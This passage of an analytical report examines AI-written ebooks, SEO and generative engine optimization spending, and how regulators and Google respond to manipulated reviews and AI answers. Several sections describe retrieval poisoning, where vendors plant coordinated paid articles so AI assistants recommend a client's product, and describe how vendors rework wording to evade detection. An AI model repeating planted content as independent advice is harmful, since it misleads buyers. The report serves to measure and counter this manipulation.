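It is unclear whether mass-produced books harm or benefit buyers overall. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran an AI detector on previews of 48,193 books. The share with detected AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to about 30% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and over 60% during 2025.

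The researchers measured a book's quality mainly by how many ratings it received, as a stand-in for sales. Average quality fell, and books with AI text attracted about 61% fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Their star ratings were also lower. Using a model, the researchers estimated that books with AI text still raised the consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) from each year's new releases, by 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025.

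A simple version of their model shows how this can happen. Surplus is proportional to

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{\delta_j}\Big),$$

where $\delta_j$ measures how much readers like book $j$. Suppose there are five books, and $e^{\delta_j}$ is 0.2 for each. The sum is 1 and the surplus is $\ln 2$, or 0.693. Now add ten poor books with a value of 0.01 each. The number of books has tripled and their average appeal has fallen from 0.2 to 0.07, but the sum has risen to 1.1 and the surplus to 0.742, which is 7% higher. A few readers like one of the new books best, and everyone else can still choose from the original five.

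In this formula, an extra book can never make readers worse off, because each one adds to the sum. But the model leaves out the cost of comparing books. Suppose a reader opens previews at random until one of the original five books turns up. This takes one preview when only those five are on sale, and an average of 2.7 when all fifteen are. If the original choice was worth $2 to the reader, the 7% gain is worth 14 cents. If each preview takes 10 cents' worth of the reader's time, the extra searching costs 17 cents, so the reader is worse off.

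Real readers use rankings, star ratings and authors' names instead of choosing at random. This should reduce the search cost, as long as sellers aren't manipulating the rankings and ratings. Goldberg and Lam (2025) model creative markets with consumer search and congestion, and show that generative AI can have several different effects. In their data, AI firms crowded out other producers' work, but the quality and variety of the goods sold increased.

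Reimers and Waldfogel also treat every sale as a sign that the buyer wanted the book. If someone buys a worthless guide to high blood pressure because they think it is good, the sale increases the estimated benefit to readers. Fake ratings would also increase it. These errors probably have little effect on the result through the most popular books, but the estimated gain comes from modestly successful books, where a few mistaken purchases could matter more.

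Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate of how much AI raises the surplus from books has changed a lot between versions. In January 2026, they suggested that the gain could eventually reach a quarter to a half. By May, they put the gain for 2025 at about 7%, or between 3.2% and 9.8% depending on how readily readers switch between books. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), says only that the gain was modest. These estimates leave out search costs, so it isn't clear that the true figure is above zero.

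There is little sign of harm to existing authors' output. Authors who had published before language models arrived released more books from 2024 onwards, and the number and popularity of books without detected AI text stayed about the same. The study didn't measure authors' incomes, so it doesn't show whether they held up.

### Industry spending as a measure of waste

Some writers use the size of the SEO industry to suggest how much companies waste competing for visibility. They most often quote $80 billion a year. That figure seems to come from a 2016 forecast by the market research firm Borrell Associates of what US businesses would spend on SEO by 2020, rather than from data on actual spending.

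Even an accurate total would not be an estimate of waste. Suppose the maker of a blood-pressure monitor spends $100,000 on SEO and GEO in a year (the amounts are invented):

| Spending | Amount | Resources used without helping buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Faster pages and accurate, complete specifications | $40,000 | $0 |
| Extra pages that only move the site up the ranking | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| Placements, of which $15,000 is profit for the outlets | $25,000 | $10,000 |
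| Total | $100,000 | $45,000 |

Better specifications help buyers even if the maker only wanted a higher ranking. The outlets' profit is a transfer. The remaining $45,000 paid for work that could have produced something useful instead. Nobody has good data on how the industry's spending divides between these uses, so the 45% can't be applied to the $80 billion or any other total.

Spending also leaves out the harm to others, including buyers who end up with a worse monitor and search engines that have to filter the extra pages. This omission matters more as text gets cheaper. In Tullock's contest, cheaper pages leave total spending unchanged, but there are more of them, so the burden on everyone else grows. The Fudan team bought GEO articles for $14, for example, but that price doesn't indicate how much people could lose by believing them.

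### What an estimate for AI answers would need

None of these estimates covers purchases that follow an AI assistant's advice. The loss to buyers in a year could be written as

$$L = N \times c \times f \times d ,$$

where $N$ is the number of purchases that people make after asking an AI service, $c$ is the share in which manipulation changed the recommended product, $f$ is the share of those buyers who follow the changed recommendation, and $d$ is how much less the product is worth to them, after allowing for any difference in price. These numbers are purely illustrative:

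| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases after asking an AI service ($N$) | 100 million | 100 million |
| Recommendations changed by manipulation ($c$) | 2% | 10% |
| Buyers who follow the changed recommendation ($f$) | 30% | 50% |
| Average loss per mistaken purchase ($d$) | $10 | $20 |
| Total loss to buyers ($L$) | $6 million | $100 million |

The two totals differ by a factor of almost 17, although none of the inputs in the high case seems absurd. Most of that gap comes from $c$. If researchers knew $c$ exactly, the totals would differ by a factor of only about 3.3.

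The share of changed recommendations, $c$, is easy to get wrong. Tang and colleagues' naming rates don't measure it, because some clients would have appeared anyway. Most laboratory tests don't measure it either, because they ensure that the model is given the manipulated text. An AI company could measure $c$ by hiding suspected placements from a random sample of answers and recording how often the recommendation changes. If it could also link answers to purchases, it could estimate $f$ from the same test. For an AI agent that buys without asking its user, $f$ would be close to 100%.

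The average loss, $d$, can't be estimated from the AI company's records alone, because a click or a sale doesn't show whether the product was any good. Returns and complaints would reveal some mistakes, but would miss an inaccurate monitor that its owner trusts. Independent product tests would be better. The loss on some purchases could be negative, if a little-known seller used GEO to promote a product that was better than the usual recommendation. Averaging only over products that researchers know to be bad would therefore overstate $d$.

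Akesson's design would suit this question well. Researchers could give some shoppers an assistant that reads ordinary pages and others the same assistant with planted pages added, let them win what they choose, and value the products using independent test results. This would measure $f$ and $d$ together without misleading anyone who was spending their own money. Researchers would still need figures from AI companies for $N$ and $c$ to calculate a national total.

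## Enforcement cases and changes in platform rules

Regulators and platforms acted before there were good estimates of the harm. Their cases are also evidence about manipulation, but they are a skewed sample, because a case exists only if somebody notices the conduct, investigators connect it to a particular firm, and an agency decides the firm is worth pursuing. Michael Smith's music fraud involved billions of streams and $8 million, so it was hard to miss and worth prosecuting. A blood-pressure monitor with 20 bought reviews would probably go unnoticed.

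### The US rule on reviews and its first cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has long brought cases over deceptive reviews under its general powers. In 2024 it adopted a rule against specific practices, which took effect on October 21 of that year. Dudukovich (2026), in *Seeing Stars*, a lawyer's guide to the rule, lists six things that it forbids:

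- writing, buying, selling or publishing reviews by people who don't exist, never used the product or misdescribe their experience
- rewarding reviews on condition that they are positive (or negative)
- posting reviews as an insider, such as a manager or employee, without disclosing the connection
- running a review site that looks independent but belongs to a firm whose products it covers
- suppressing reviews by intimidation, or publishing only the good ones as if they were most or all of those received
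- buying or selling fake followers, likes or views

The refunds that Amazon sellers offer for five-star reviews clearly break this rule, but much of GEO probably doesn't. A software company that ranks its own product first on its own branded blog isn't posing as an independent review site, and a paid article doesn't have to contain a review. The general law against deceptive advertising still applies to both.

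The rule also allows the FTC to go straight to a federal court and ask for more than $53,000 per violation. So far it has used this power sparingly. These are its main recent actions on reviews, including two that don't rest on the rule:

| Target | Alleged conduct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sitejabber, a review platform | Presented ratings from people still waiting for their purchase as product reviews | Order against repeating it, no payment |
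| Rytr, an AI writing service | Let subscribers generate false reviews | Order in 2024, which the FTC set aside in December 2025 |
| Ten unnamed companies | Possible violations of the rule | Warning letters in December 2025 |
| TruHeight, a supplement maker | Reviews by employees, rewards for five stars, unsupported health claims | $4 million judgment, of which $750,000 is payable |
| Premium Home Service, a repair company | Thousands of invented local businesses with invented reviews | Lawsuit filed in May 2026 |

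Sitejabber paid nothing because its conduct fell outside the FTC's consumer reviews rule, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews* explains. The FTC's warning letters were the first public step in enforcing the rule, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

TruHeight sold supplements that it said made children and teenagers taller. The FTC alleged that employees and vendors wrote some of its reviews, that customers received free products or discounts for five-star reviews, and that bots ran social media profiles posing as real users. *FTC Takes TruHeight's Growth Claims Down a Few Pegs*, by the consumer watchdog TINA.org, describes thousands of reviews fabricated by employees or AI chatbots. The company and its two principals could not pay the full $4 million, so the FTC will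 suspend the rest once they have paid $750,000. Both amounts cover the health claims as well as the fake reviews.

Premium Home Service allegedly created more than 15,000 fictitious profiles on Google Search and Google Maps, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*. The FTC says the company posted five-star reviews to dilute genuine one-star ones. People who called a seemingly local number reached operators elsewhere, including in the Philippines, and in many cases no technician came. According to the complaint, this had gone on since at least 2018. The Department of Justice, which filed the case jointly with the state of Illinois, is asking for a permanent injunction, civil penalties and compensation for customers.

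Both companies allegedly did much more than use fake reviews. Customers have an obvious reason to complain when a repair company doesn't turn up, but someone who buys a mediocre monitor that works may never suspect the reviews. The cases are therefore examples of crude, harmful schemes, and provide little evidence about sellers who use fake reviews to promote ordinary products.

Changes in policy also affect which cases survive. The FTC voted three to two to approve the original Rytr order, which barred the company from selling any service for generating reviews. A year later, in the same week as the warning letters, the agency set the order aside. It found that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer's *FTC Updates (December 22-26, 2025)* (2026). One reasonable argument for the reversal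 is that honest customers also use AI to write reviews. But the agency had changed its view of the same conduct, so a fall in the number of cases does not necessarily mean less manipulation.

Whether fines deter sellers depends on how likely sellers are to have to pay them. The monitor maker who spends $800 on 20 reviews and earns an extra $30 a day for 100 days makes $2,200. At $53,000 per review, the maximum penalty would be $1.06 million, so a one in 480 chance of paying it would make the scheme unprofitable. There were two cases in the rule's first 19 months, which amounts to one cheating seller in 22,500 even if He and colleagues' estimate of up to 4.5 million such sellers is 100 times too high. Small firms also can't pay $1 million. If the monitor maker could pay at most $50,000, the chance would have to be 4.4%. Dudukovich reports class actions in three states and challenges before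 an advertising industry body, which raise the chance somewhat, but probably not to 4.4%.

The UK puts more responsibility on platforms. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, sites that publish reviews have had to take reasonable steps against fake ones since April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. Its cases against Google and Amazon, which began in 2021 under older law, ended without fines after both companies promised changes. In January 2025 Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses that it catches using fake reviews. In June Amazon agreed to penalise the sellers and reviewers responsible, and to ban them where necessary.

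One agreement of this kind can affect thousands of sellers, more than any series of lawsuits could reach. The effect on buyers is less certain. In the shopping experiments, Akesson's general warning offset part of the loss, and Alma's notice about moderation had no effect. Google's warning may work better because it names a particular business, but neither experiment tested a warning that does so.

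### China's campaign against "AI data poisoning"

Chinese law already forbids much of what GEO vendors do. The Advertising Law requires advertising to be recognisable as such, and Tang and colleagues report that a 2024 enforcement guide applies this to unlabelled online promotion. By that standard, an unlabelled placement is covert advertising even if its content is true. The same placement would pass Fu Zhong's test, which depends only on whether the content is false. Zhang Dezhi told Beijing Youth Daily that laws on unfair competition, e-commerce and the use of people's names and likenesses could also apply.

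After the March 2026 national broadcast about the fictitious wristband, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, launched a campaign against the misuse of AI applications. The campaign made "AI data poisoning" a priority, and in September the regulator's second-phase bulletin named malicious marketing through generative engine optimization (GEO) as one form of it. Most of this marketing is retrieval poisoning.

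The campaign's effect is hard to see. In June, Beijing Youth Daily found that the trade had continued and that the exposure had made it better known. Vendors who had once offered to make a model recommend a product now offered to improve the "accuracy" of the model's information about a brand. The newspaper reports no fines. Fu said there had been few cases because they require knowledge of law, publicity and platforms, and local officials are still learning how the trade works.

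Manipulation is also hard to prove. Lian Yunbo said that a single article may look like ordinary promotion, and that its purpose is clear only from the whole batch. AI answers can also change from one day to the next, so an investigator may be unable to reproduce a distorted one. The article describes how everyone involved can deny responsibility: the brand points to its vendor, the vendor says it only optimised some content, and the AI company says it only collected what was on the web.

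Tang and colleagues observed that the bicycle brand with the "one king and four queens" hierarchy kept using rankings after the broadcast, in 87 of its 118 placements from March to August. In the first days of September, 71 of its 80 placements took other forms. Many warned readers that rankings or AI answers were misleading, then explained the brand's "real" standing. Most of the accounts behind the new articles had posted rankings for the brand in August.

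The switch coincided with the regulator's bulletin, but the client may simply have ordered a new style. If the bulletin did cause the switch, the vendor adapted within days and kept its accounts. Across the network, the number of accounts publishing placements each month did not fall after the March broadcast. Public exposure seems to have changed the articles' appearance much more than their number.

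### Google's rules on mass-produced pages and AI answers

Google can rank a site lower or remove it from search results for violating Google's spam policies, without proving that anyone broke a law. In March 2024, Google (2024) announced new policies on mass-produced content, expired web addresses that people buy for their old reputation, and trusted sites that rent out space to others.

Google's policy on "scaled content abuse" covers bulk pages made mainly to manipulate rankings, not to help users. It applies "no matter how it's created", so AI writing is neither necessary nor sufficient for a violation. This makes the policy better targeted than an AI-text detector, but it requires someone at Google to judge the publisher's purpose. That may not be hard for some GEO accounts, because an account with hundreds of product rankings and nine followers is evidently not written for readers.

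Google said in April 2024 that search results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, but it did not publish the data behind that figure. A single before-and-after figure also would not show whether spam slowly returned later, as Bevendorff and colleagues found affiliate pages did between the updates they tracked.

In May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to AI answers. The old definition covered attempts to get content ranked highly, and the new one adds attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (Search Engine Land). PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that the update applies existing rules and adds none. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google says it was already enforcing them. If so, the rules were in force in February, when Google's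 AI repeated Thomas Germain's hot-dog ranking within a day. The new wording serves as a warning to marketers, but there is no reason to expect it to help Google catch pages that its old system missed.

The policies also leave much of GEO uncovered. They apply to Google Search but not to ChatGPT or other assistants. Google penalizes the site that hosts an article, and the company that paid for the article often doesn't own that site. A vendor who loses an account can open another, and the client's own site keeps its rank. Google could demote the client instead, but then a rival could sabotage an honest company by buying clumsy placements in its name.

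### Google's reputation policy and the European Commission

Google's policy against using another site's reputation to rank higher has caused the most serious dispute. Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site, so a marketing firm can pay a newspaper to host its product reviews and have them rank higher than they would on the firm's own site. The policy applies when the newspaper's reputation is the main reason for publishing the reviews there. It exempts forums, wire services, and advertorials meant for the publication's own readers.

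After publishers complained, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against Google on November 13, 2025, as eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* records. The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms, among other duties, to treat the businesses that depend on them fairly. EUbusiness reports that the Commission was concerned that Google was demoting news media for carrying content from commercial partners, a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money.

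In May 2026, Google offered changes to its spam policy that might help it avoid an EU antitrust fine, according to The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) then announced that, from August 30, manual penalties under this policy would no longer affect searches in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). In those countries, Google may instead treat the rented section of a site as separate from the rest, so that the section gradually comes to rank on its own merits.

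Suppose Google rates a newspaper's pages at 80 out of 100, and a marketing firm's reviews of monitors would earn 30 on their own. If the newspaper hosts the reviews, they may start near 80. A manual penalty might push them close to zero, while rating them separately from the newspaper would move them towards 30.

Separation seems fairer to a publisher whose commercial section is useful, because it removes only the ranking advantage the section borrowed from the rest of the site. But it is a weak deterrent, because at worst the marketing firm loses a ranking it never earned. Separation also isn't automatic and takes time, so the section can keep earning money until it happens. *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the US technology-policy think tank ITIF, presents the change as a cost of European regulation, since the policy was meant to protect the quality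 of search results.

The Commission has good reason to look closely at Google's motives. Google decides which commercial pages are spam and also sells advertising beside the results, and the Commission fined it in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service. Berman and Katona's model implies that Google can profit from suppressing SEO even where SEO helps users. Google therefore has a motive to be too strict, but that doesn't show that it was.

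Clearer criteria help with part of the problem. Google now says it looks at whether a section matches the host's design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. Under these criteria, Google would probably leave alone a labelled coupon section that a publisher edits with a partner. Outside Europe, it would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil that a business magazine copied from a marketplace and did not link to from any of its main pages. Sites can ask Google to reconsider, and eligible ones can then go to mediation.

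Publishing the criteria helps honest publishers, but it also lets everyone else see what to imitate. A matching layout, a named author and a link in the menu are easy to add. Real editorial checking takes more work and makes the page better, so a reviewer should probably give it the most weight.

The European change also makes it possible to measure the policy's effects. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* points out that the same page can now rank differently depending on the searcher's location. Researchers could run the same English product searches in Dublin and London, compare them with results from before August 30, and have people rate the pages without knowing which city they came from. If ITIF is right, quality should have fallen in Dublin relative to London. If quality hardly differs between the two cities, the old penalties were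 hurting publishers without helping searchers much.

### How the remedies cope with evasion

The usual remedies, most clearly disclosure, work best on sellers who don't try hard to evade them. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* that AI answers themselves should disclose commercial influence. An assistant can pass on a label it finds on a page, but most placements carry none. Honest sellers may also lose sales by using labels, since the AI agents in Allouah and colleagues' mock marketplace were slightly less likely to choose products tagged as sponsored. A seller who hides the payment avoids that loss, so a disclosure rule rewards cheating unless somebody finds the hidden payments.

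These campaigns are easier to find by examining accounts than by examining articles. The laboratory filters had trouble with fluent text, and the bicycle campaign shows how quickly a vendor can change its wording. Vendors would find it harder to stop coordinating accounts. Tang and colleagues found that, for a typical lesser-known client on Bilibili, in 61.5% of the weeks when an account promoted the client, another account did too. If each account had kept its own schedule, the figure would have been 29.4%. Vendors could space out their posts and write a new title for each, but that would make campaigns slower and more expensive, which matters to a client launching a product.

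Account-level enforcement could also start with the 116 accounts, 5.8% of those analysed, that carried 27.5% of the network's placements. Removing them would hurt vendors only for a while, because vendors already treat accounts as disposable. More than half of the accounts that joined in 2025 had published no placements in the last 60 days of the study. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators pursue the agencies and their pools of accounts, since nearly 200 accounts can serve one client.

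The main danger is flagging honest behavior by mistake, because honest companies also send the same announcement to many outlets on the same day. Tang's membership rule wrongly classed most of the few ordinary accounts in its test as members, so a platform that banned accounts on that basis alone would punish innocent people. The platform could more safely use the signal to choose accounts for human review, or to stop an assistant from counting 20 coordinated articles as 20 independent sources. An honest company loses little if an assistant counts its press release only once.

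Limiting which sources an assistant may use is a blunter approach. Beijing Youth Daily reports that people in the Chinese news industry want an official list of trusted sources, modelled on the one for online news. DeepSeek's low citation rates in the Fudan and GEOHunter tests suggest that strict grading can keep out cheap posts. But news organisations would profit from such a list. Wang Sheng, an executive at the state-owned People's Daily Online, told the newspaper that the March exposure was good news for the media, because models would prioritise their carefully checked content. GEO vendors already pay news sites, and some outlets on the list would sell placements. A list could therefore make placements more expensive without ending them, and small sellers with good products would have fewer ways to be found.

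A list of trusted sites therefore needs a rule like Google's reputation policy to stop those sites from charging others to publish under their trusted status. Such a rule would raise the same dispute over who decides which commercial articles are legitimate.

Outside audits can supply evidence that other remedies lack. Regulators could buy placements for something that doesn't exist, as the Fudan team and Tang's team did, then save the AI answers as they appear and trace the payment to the vendor. Saving the answers would address Lian's objection that distorted answers vanish before anyone can prove the distortion. Vendors also can't easily tell a test purchase from a real order. A test purchase proves what one vendor did, but investigators need the vendor's accounts and the AI company's records to learn how many real clients the vendor served and how many buyers it misled. Regulators may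 be able to demand these documents, but outside researchers usually can't.
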